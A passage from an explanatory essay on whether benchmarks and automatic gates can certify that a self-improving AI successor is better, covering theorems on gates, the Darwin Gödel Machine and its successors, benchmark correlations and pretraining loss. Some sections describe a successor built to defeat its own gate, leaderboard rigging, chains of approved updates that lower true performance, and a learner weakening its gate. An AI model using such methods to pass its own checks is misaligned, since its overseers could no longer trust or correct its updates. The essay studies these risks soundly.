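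Weighting benchmarks equally is also a choice, and its effect depends on the units. A benchmark scored in dollars, from 0 to 10,000, would outweigh one scored as a percentage. Alexander counts only wins for this reason. He points out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment. That is a fair objection to averaging arbitrary rewards, but counting only wins ignores the size of a loss, which allows the kind of decline that the three updates produced.

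Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings based on averages can change when random answers replace some of a task's correct ones. This replacement shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it works much like giving the task less weight. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more such changes could alter the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 across seven established benchmarks and three that they built for comparison. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, some model could move about 45 places out of 100 even if every task kept at least half of its correct answers.

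Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant, which is debatable because an average is supposed to measure the gaps. But the finding matters for claims of generality, because rankings depend most on the weights in benchmarks with very different tasks, which seem the best place to look for general improvement.

An average can also rise through specialisation. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, warned that a system may score higher on average by improving on only one group of tasks. It may even get worse on the others. If a successor gains 30 points on each of three programming benchmarks and loses 5 points on each of seven others, its average over the ten rises by 5.5 points.

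Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task puts the model first on that task and doesn't change its scores on the others. They did this calculation for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks. Half of the models could reach the highest average after training on 13 tasks or fewer, with no improvement on the rest. When models were ranked by win rate instead, the median was 22 tasks. An exceptional score on one task can make up for several mediocre ones in an average, but first place adds the same amount to a win rate however large the lead. Win rates are therefore harder to manipulate in this way, though they make the ranking depend on which other models are included.

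If the successor is far enough ahead on every benchmark, the tester needs neither votes nor weights. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, each a random sample of 1,000 tasks from its own distribution. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them gives a margin of 10.3 points for each. If the successor leads by more than that on all ten, the tester can certify, with 95% confidence, that its average is higher on all ten distributions, and therefore on any mixture of them. The successor may still do worse on individual tasks, or on kinds of work the ten benchmarks don't cover.

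## Whether an automatic check can certify a successor

A developer comparing two models can choose the tasks, study the results and reconsider. A self-improving system has to make the same comparison automatically, often many times. The current agent, or a program working with it, proposes a successor, and an automatic procedure called a *gate* accepts or rejects it. An accepted successor becomes the current agent, and the process repeats. The gate might be a test suite, a model trained to score outputs or an automated reviewer, but it must always give an answer, or the process stalls.

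Moser and colleagues define two properties that such a gate should have. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only successors with a higher true score than the current agent, and *complete* if it accepts every such successor proposed. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. In October 2026 they proved that no gate that always halts has both properties for all programs.

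### A program that defeats its gate

The theorem needs only one task, whereas the argument from dominance requires counting every scoring rule as a task. In this task, a program receives the input 0 and scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1. It scores 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. An improvement is a change in score from 0 to 1, and improvements exist because many programs output 1.

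Certifying a successor is hard even when the successor isn't designed to fool the automatic check. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and the proposed successor searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. The successor is an improvement exactly when the conjecture is false, so a check that always correctly decides whether a successor is an improvement would settle this conjecture and every other conjecture of this form.

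Moser and colleagues' proof uses a successor that relies on the gate's own verdict to defeat it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, allows a program to use its own full description, so the successor can run the gate on the current program and itself. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts the successor and 1 if the gate rejects it.

If the gate accepts the successor, the successor scores 0, which is no better than the current program, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the successor scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement and isn't complete. The successor always halts because the gate does. Every gate therefore fails on at least one successor, even though it can read the successor's code as well as test it.

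Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure that always halts can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Scores higher than the current program" is such a property if some program can beat the current one and the score depends only on the function computed, as average reward in a simulated world does.

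Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their second theorem covers a task that seems easier. A search procedure receives a list of proposals and the code that generates it, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the current program. Picking the first proposal makes that proposal worthless, while picking any other misses the only improvement.

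### Coin tosses, secrecy and human judges

Allowing the gate to make occasional errors doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and errs on any given pair of programs with probability at most 1/3. Because it halts however the coins land, the number of tosses it can make for each pair is bounded. An ordinary program can therefore try every sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. Accepting whenever that probability is at least one half would give a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

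This doesn't rule out a test that certifies an average improvement from a random sample of tasks, with a 5% chance of error. Such a test isn't complete, because it rejects improvements too small to exceed its margin. It also scores only observable behavior, and no finite amount of observation shows that a program will never output 1.

Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from building the self-defeating successor, but that successor still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help either, because for every state the gate can be in, some successor defeats it in that state. The proofs assume a computable procedure, so the theorems don't rule out gates that consult people, but they also don't show that people would recognise every improvement.

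These are worst-case results. A real update seldom contains a working copy of the gate that checks it, and the theorems don't show how often a gate would be wrong about ordinary updates. Moser and colleagues accept that useful gates may exist for restricted settings, but they rule out a guarantee that covers every program.

### Restrictions that restore a guarantee

One such setting limits running time. Each program has T steps, and only answers within that time count. There are finitely many proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. Moser and colleagues show that a search procedure can then run every program and compare the scores. The procedure always halts, returns only improvements in the time-limited score, and finds one if the proposals include any.

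The self-defeating successor no longer works, because it has to run the search procedure, which takes more than T steps. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Knowing the structure of the task can also let a finite test settle infinitely many cases. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* gives an example in which an unknown rule looks at some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. There are eight such rules, one for each choice of digits, including none. Testing the numbers 1, 2 and 4 checks each digit separately, so three correct answers identify the rule for every whole number. Testing 3, 5 and 6 isn't enough, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6.

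The same paper proves that no general procedure can find a sufficient set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. A search will eventually find an input that separates the two programs if they behave differently somewhere. If they always behave alike, no test is needed, but the search never ends, so it can't establish that they are equivalent.

### Five approved updates that halve the true score

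A time limit restores the guarantee only for the time-limited score. In Moser and colleagues' chain of programs, that score rises while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but always misses the time limit. After each update, the program solves one more task within the limit but no longer solves one of the others.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Time-limited score | True score |
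|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second update | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Third update | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth update | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Fifth update | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the time-limited score accepts all five updates. That score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of the programs refers to itself.

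If late answers are worthless, each update dominates its predecessor on the ten tasks, because it solves in time every task its predecessor did, plus one more. If late answers count in full, the predecessor dominates. Whether the chain is a decline therefore depends on what people need. For a collision-warning system, where a late answer is useless, the last program would be the best of the six.

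If late answers do matter, a longer time limit reveals the loss. The slow programs in this chain pause for just over T steps before answering. Once the limit covers the pause and the answer, the scores are 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. However, someone could build the same kind of chain with pauses that exceed the longer limit.

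### Demanding a proof

Another way to avoid false approvals is to accept a successor only if it comes with a proof that it is better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a system, whose initial code contains a problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the code, the environment and the machine's *utility function*, which measures success and accounts for the computation used. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving its code alone.

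A machine that leaves its code alone can still find a better change later, so the proof also has to show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted change globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

What the machine can prove depends largely on its axioms. In the toy world, an axiom that the third answer is yes makes it easy to prove that YYY beats YYN. Without information about the third answer, no such proof exists, because each system scores higher on half the keys. If the axiom is wrong, the machine can prove that a change is good when it is harmful.

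Even with correct axioms, the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many of them. A program can list all the provable improvements by working through every possible proof, but no program can list all the true ones, because it would have to identify every current program that scores 0, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list all the true ones by adding the missed ones to the provable ones.

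Schmidhuber was not worried by this limit, because he thought people can't do much either when a change has no proof of its usefulness. That reasoning seems hasty, because people often adopt useful changes on evidence, without proof. Ten years later, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that the Gödel machine had still not been implemented, and proposed judging changes by their observed effects instead.

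### Accepting benchmark evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with benchmark results. The system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites the program while the model stays fixed. The first version of the agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

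The system keeps an archive of versions. In each round it picks a parent, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The scores mainly affect which versions have offspring and which one the researchers choose at the end.

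This gate admits worse versions by design. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required a higher score every time would have blocked that line of descent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a programming benchmark in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. One would expect a smaller gain on the full benchmark when the search selects its winner on the smaller set. These scores are out of date because the language models used date from 2024 and early 2025.

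Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with different models and on the benchmark that each agent's search hadn't used.

| Transfer test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

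This is good evidence that the changes did more than exploit one benchmark, but the transfer was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, whereas the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The tests also covered only coding. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" signs of general progress.

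### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, report that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to what its descendants achieve. The earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this problem by choosing parents by the pooled results of an agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of a measure of this kind would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate this measure from the descendants tested so far.

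The assumption is also doubtful outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested the original system on predicting whether conferences accept papers and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. Its median score was 0.0 on both. The paper's new system, which can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, reached 0.710 and 0.372. A version of the original system that people had adapted to each task reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences from the new system weren't statistically significant. Part of the gain on paper acceptance came from learning the required output format, which the starting agent got wrong and so scored 0.0. *Hyperagents* says its results don't establish unbounded improvement.

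Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the agent more evidence for each rewrite, such as its record on several tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task. They compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same starting agent and number of test runs. Both searches used Polyglot tasks, and the researchers then tested the winning agents, unchanged, on two other coding benchmarks.

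| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

A check based only on Polyglot would have approved the Huxley-Gödel agent for its 27-point gain, although the agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro. That drop could be chance, since it would amount to two more failures on 60 tasks, the number used in the main experiments. The Mendel agent improved on all three benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues caution that they ran few independent searches.

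Iacob and colleagues let the evaluator change as well. In their coding experiments, one agent writes code and another reviews it, and the reviewer's verdicts help guide the search. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best coder passed 82.1% of tasks the search had never used, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a similar search without the evolving reviewer.

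The fixed cases screen each proposed replacement for the reviewer. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within 2 points of its true accuracy, a replacement that passes can be at most 4 points worse than the reviewer it replaces. This limits the damage from one bad replacement, but only on the kind of case in the fixed set.

### Keeping a self-modifying learner able to learn

A change that raises a learner's score today can make its future learning less reliable. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that can enlarge the set of rules they choose from. It measures the flexibility of a set by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the set's rules can label in every possible way.

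In their example, a rule answers yes wherever a polynomial is positive. Polynomials of degree 1, whose graphs are straight lines, can give any two points any combination of labels, but can't label three points yes, no, yes in order. Each extra degree raises the VC dimension by one and never worsens the best possible fit to the existing data. A learner that evaluates changes by fit alone can therefore keep raising the degree until it fits every label, even if the labels are random.

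Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps the classical learning guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Under that guarantee, a sufficiently large sample leads to near-best performance, whatever the distribution of examples. Limiting each set of rules separately isn't enough, because a set with one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but many such sets can together contain every possible rule.

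One proposed gate has two requirements. The successor's rules must belong to a set with a limited VC dimension, chosen before anyone sees the held-back data. Its error rate on those data must also be at least 2ε + τ below the current learner's, where ε is the largest likely sampling error for any rule in the set and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. The same data can be used for many decisions because ε covers all the rules at once.

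Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2 points. The gate then requires an observed gain of 8 points, so it will usually reject a change that lowers the true error rate by 5 points. If the learner's error rate starts at 30% and the best rule in the larger set has an error rate of 10%, the gate can accept at most ten changes. Like the test on random tasks, this gate is very probably sound but far from complete.

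A learner may still do well without the guarantee, as large neural networks do. The proposed gate also relies on the assumptions that all the data come independently from one fixed distribution and that the learner can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues say the gate needs protection, perhaps by another gate, but they don't claim to solve the problem of how to protect the second gate.

### When a score gain is evidence about deployment

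A successor can also beat its predecessor in testing but do worse in deployment. Lu gives conditions under which a higher test score counts as evidence about performance in deployment.

Before each test, the tester fixes the successor, the number of tasks m, the required gain τ and the permitted probability of error δ. The tester also sets an allowance b for how much the test might overstate the gain in deployment. Both systems then attempt m fresh, independently drawn tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The gate accepts only if the successor's average lead is greater than

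τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

The last term is Hoeffding's margin. If b is large enough, the check has at most a probability δ of accepting a successor whose true gain in deployment is τ or less.

With 16 tasks that each end in a win or a loss, δ at 5%, and both τ and b at zero, the successor needs at least 13 wins. If the two systems are equally good, it gets that many about 1.1% of the time.

Every proposal the gate tests, including those it rejects, uses up some of the permitted error. In a loop with no planned end, the allowance can start at 2.5% for the first test and halve with each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. But later tests then need more tasks to keep the margin at 10 points, from about 740 fresh tasks for the first proposal to about 14,500 for the hundredth.

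An automatic check needs fresh tasks even if its test is secret. AIDE², a self-improving system described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Lu shows how reusing the same hidden test can go wrong. Suppose the test is one task drawn from 100, and each of 100 candidates can solve only one task, different for each candidate. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing, but if the loop tries all 100, one is certain to pass, even though it can solve only 1% of the tasks.

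The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't meet Lu's conditions, because it scores its versions on the same tasks and sets no limit on the total probability of error. Its search scores therefore certify nothing about deployment. The transfer tests are better evidence, but they also lack an estimate of b.

No amount of testing can supply that estimate. In another of Lu's examples, the test always shows a gain of 1, but deployment actually brings a loss of 1. With the allowance b set to zero, more tests only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong answer. The correct value of b is 2, which no successor can pass because the average gain can't exceed 1. To justify a smaller allowance, the tester needs to know how the test differs from real use.

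## How far measured improvements spread across tasks

We can better judge how well a test predicts real use if we know how often gains on one kind of task have come with gains on others. In real scores, this has happened much more often than it would if every possible task counted equally, in which case gains would coincide only by chance.

### How closely benchmarks agree

The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A *rank correlation* is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

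If scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.68 between two benchmarks means that whichever of two models scores higher on one also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time. At a correlation of 0.79, this happens about 80% of the time. With equal weights on all tasks and no ties, the figure would be 50%. A win on one benchmark is therefore evidence about a quite different one, although the order reverses for about one pair of models in four.

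These correlations don't contradict the theorems. Every benchmark has a reversed version that gives points for wrong answers, and swapping one benchmark for its reverse turns a correlation of 0.68 into −0.68, so the average over both versions is zero. The correlations show that the tasks people write down are a very unusual selection from all possible tasks. Weighting all possible tasks equally is therefore a bad assumption for work that resembles those benchmarks.

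The correlations probably overstate how widely the gains from a single update spread. Epoch AI warns that they are higher when the models are years apart, because such models differ on almost any task. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, shared by all benchmarks, and a part specific to the benchmark. If the general part makes up 68% of the variance, two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.68. Among models released close together, the general part varies less. If its variance is a quarter as large and the specific part's is unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.32), or about 0.35. Two benchmarks would then rank two models in the same order only about six times in ten.

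### One general factor or several

Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the *positive manifold*. Researchers use *factor analysis* to test whether a few unobserved quantities could produce all those correlations.

A closely related method, *principal component analysis*, is easier to describe. It puts every benchmark on a common scale and looks for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. That sum is the first component, and the method reports what share of the total variation it accounts for. A second component then captures as much as possible of what remains. With 39 unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about 1/39 of the variation, or 3%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.68, it would account for

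(1 + 38 × 0.68) / 39 ≈ 69%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated each of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as a person taking 14 tests, one per benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks were strongly positively correlated (a "positive manifold"). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well.

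The post's joke name for the second dimension, "Claudiness", refers to Anthropic's Claude models. In notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an Epoch paper, a reader describes Claudiness as being good at code and bad at everything else. An update that moved a model along this dimension alone would improve some scores and lower others without changing the model's general level.

Researchers don't agree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, with one by Ilić from the same year, which found a single general factor. It attributes the disagreement to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. That seems right, and it means that a different collection of models and tests could yield a different number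 of factors.

Even a strong first factor needn't be a single ability. Dhar and colleagues point out that tasks may correlate because their demands overlap, an old objection to the idea of general intelligence. If ten unrelated skills vary equally across models, and each benchmark score is the sum of eight of them, then any two benchmarks share at least six skills. Their correlation is therefore at least 6/8 = 0.75, even though no general ability underlies the skills.

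Suppose an update raises four of the skills by 1 point each and lowers a fifth by 1 point. Each benchmark leaves out only two skills, so it includes at least two of the improved ones and gains at least 1 point overall. The updated model scores higher on every benchmark built this way, but it is worse at a job that needs only the fifth skill.

Differences in training data can also make models rank similarly across tests. If one developer collects more text than another on every tested subject, its model will tend to do better on all the tests, whether or not it would do better on a subject for which neither developer collected text. Correlations across models are calculated from systems that differ in many ways at once, so they don't show how performance on every task would change if a developer changed one thing.

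### Epoch AI's combined index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average of a model's scores would depend on which ones were included. The method instead estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as a chess rating depends on both a player's results and the strength of their opponents.

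Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes out a model of this kind for a related index of mathematics questions. If θ is a model's ability, b the difficulty of a question and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 1 and b = 0, raising ability from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%. On a harder question with b = 3, the same change increases it from 5% to 12%. Epoch AI also fits curves of this shape to ECI and uses them to convert an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark.

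As long as every a is positive, a perfect fit to these curves would mean that a model with a higher index has a higher expected score on every question the index covers. But this follows from the form of the equation, which has only one number for each model. The equation can't represent an update that helps with coding and hurts writing, so any such change ends up in the errors of the fit. Those errors are small enough for the index to be useful, but according to the reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they follow patterns, unlike random noise.

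Indexes built from different benchmarks seem to give similar results overall, but they are less reliable for comparing models released close together. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. At that correlation, a model's scores on the two indexes typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations. The best models advance by about 1.2 standard deviations a year, or about 0.3 in three months, so the indexes can easily rank two models released three months apart in opposite orders.

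Both indexes also rely on existing tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the areas that ECI covers as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. It also notes that the index takes each model's best score across settings, such as effort levels. If a successor improves at the highest effort but gets worse at the cheap setting most customers use, the index records only the improvement. Epoch AI itself calls the work "just an early attempt".

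The index's weights are unequal and depend on which benchmarks exist and how well each one separates models. The index is a sensible summary for someone whose work is a mixture of the tasks those benchmarks test. A successor model that gains many points on it will probably be better at most of those tasks, but the gain doesn't certify improvement on any particular one.

### Updates that score lower

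Epoch AI publishes an index value for each version of a model, and some versions score below the one before.

| Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 143.0 |
| Grok 4.20, February 2026 | 152.1 | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 149.2 |

The 90% intervals overlap in all three cases, so these declines aren't proven. Many rises are unproven for the same reason. For example, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 155.9, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0, also overlap.

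An average can also rise when a new model fails tasks that its predecessor passed. Suppose the predecessor passes 70% of the items on a benchmark and the successor passes 80%. The predecessor may have passed anywhere from none to all of the 20% that the successor fails. If it passed all of them, the successor has lost about 29% of the items its predecessor passed (20 of 70 percentage points) and made up for the loss by passing every item its predecessor failed. The two averages are the same however many items were lost, so they don't show the size of the loss.

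To find out which case holds, a tester has to match the results item by item, and preferably run each model several times. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each item on each run, then on average 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the items will pass on the first run and fail on the second. A tester who only counted newly failed items would wrongly attribute such failures to the successor.

### Abilities that do not rise together

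Dhar and colleagues plotted models' scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI against their results on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). A model that did better on one wasn't necessarily better on the other. The paper's text gives no correlation for the plots, so it doesn't show how common these reversals are. Some disagreement is natural because ARC-AGI has correct answers, while LMArena measures what people like.

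Dhar and colleagues' own measure of generality depends on how success falls off as tasks get harder. They define the spread S of a system's success over difficulty levels h by

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. Generality is 1/S, so success concentrated on easy tasks, followed by a clean decline, counts as general.

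This measure is seriously flawed because it can give a lower score to a more capable system. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 0.11. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 20 has a generality of about 0.04, although it can do everything the first can and more.

The pace of progress also differs between kinds of task. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: an index of mathematics tests, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, ECI, and the *time horizon*. The evaluation group METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given rate of success. Progress sped up on all the measures except the WeirdML V2 index when developers began releasing models that reason step by step before answering. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to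 submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a real speed-up.

Where the speed-up occurred, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. But the three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train directly for correct ones. Epoch AI concludes that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers. This is to be expected if gains depend on the structure tasks share and on where developers direct their training effort. People whose tasks are hard to check therefore have reason to give the headline numbers less weight.

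Learning from experience is another ability that seems to lag, even when a model's general score is high. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a model played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and that as of July there was "little evidence of AI learning from experience".

Models differ even more in how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index. On the firm's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's late-October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (also at maximum effort), 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

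These are shares of the questions a model couldn't answer, so they don't measure how many it got right. Suppose all four models answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. They would then give about 24, 20, 4 and 2 wrong answers. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, all four score 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, Astra scores 36 and Argon 58. A lawyer checking citations and a novelist looking for ideas could reasonably choose different penalties, so the ranking of these models depends on a choice that neither the theorem nor the test can settle.

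### Pretraining loss as a single measure

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing benchmarks at all. During *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress at prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes comparing developers by *log-perplexity*, the average log loss per token on text the model hasn't seen. A lower log-perplexity means better prediction.

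Prediction is an appealing measure because predicting text well draws on almost anything the text might be about, and nobody has to decide what a correct answer looks like. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

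However, loss is still an average over a chosen distribution. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The average weights each token in that set equally and excludes everything else.

The probabilities that a language model gives to all possible texts of a fixed length in tokens sum to 1. A successor that gives more probability to some of these texts must give less to others, and its loss on those others is higher. It therefore can't dominate the earlier model by doing at least as well on every text. The texts with higher loss may be mostly gibberish, in which case the increase doesn't matter, but the average loss doesn't show whether they are. For example, if the loss falls by 0.1 on each of 900 tokens and rises by 0.5 on each of another 100, the average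 falls by 0.04.

By OpenAI's earlier standards, 0.04 is a lot. Cotra and colleagues at METR fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Capability has also risen while loss stayed nearly the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The two models are 27 points apart on ECI. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research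 tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but notes that it leaves this stage out.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much of models' improvement their loss doesn't reflect. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture, which suggests that OpenAI's use of its own code may matter less than the missing stage of training. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

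Loss and benchmark indexes also show different recent trends. METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss data break with their earlier trend while ECI does not, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, as when they reason at length, which loss on single tokens doesn't capture. A forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break in loss mostly reflects two years of delayed improvements to OpenAI's pretraining arriving together. Both explanations could be true. Either way, two measures that could each be considered general differ on how much models improved in 2026, so choosing one still means choosing what to count.

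### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they limited their conclusion to "well-specified tasks", on which they think the company is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

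The benchmark evidence behind this comes from Anthropic's own version of ECI, on which scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would mean that even this index measures something slightly different for different companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

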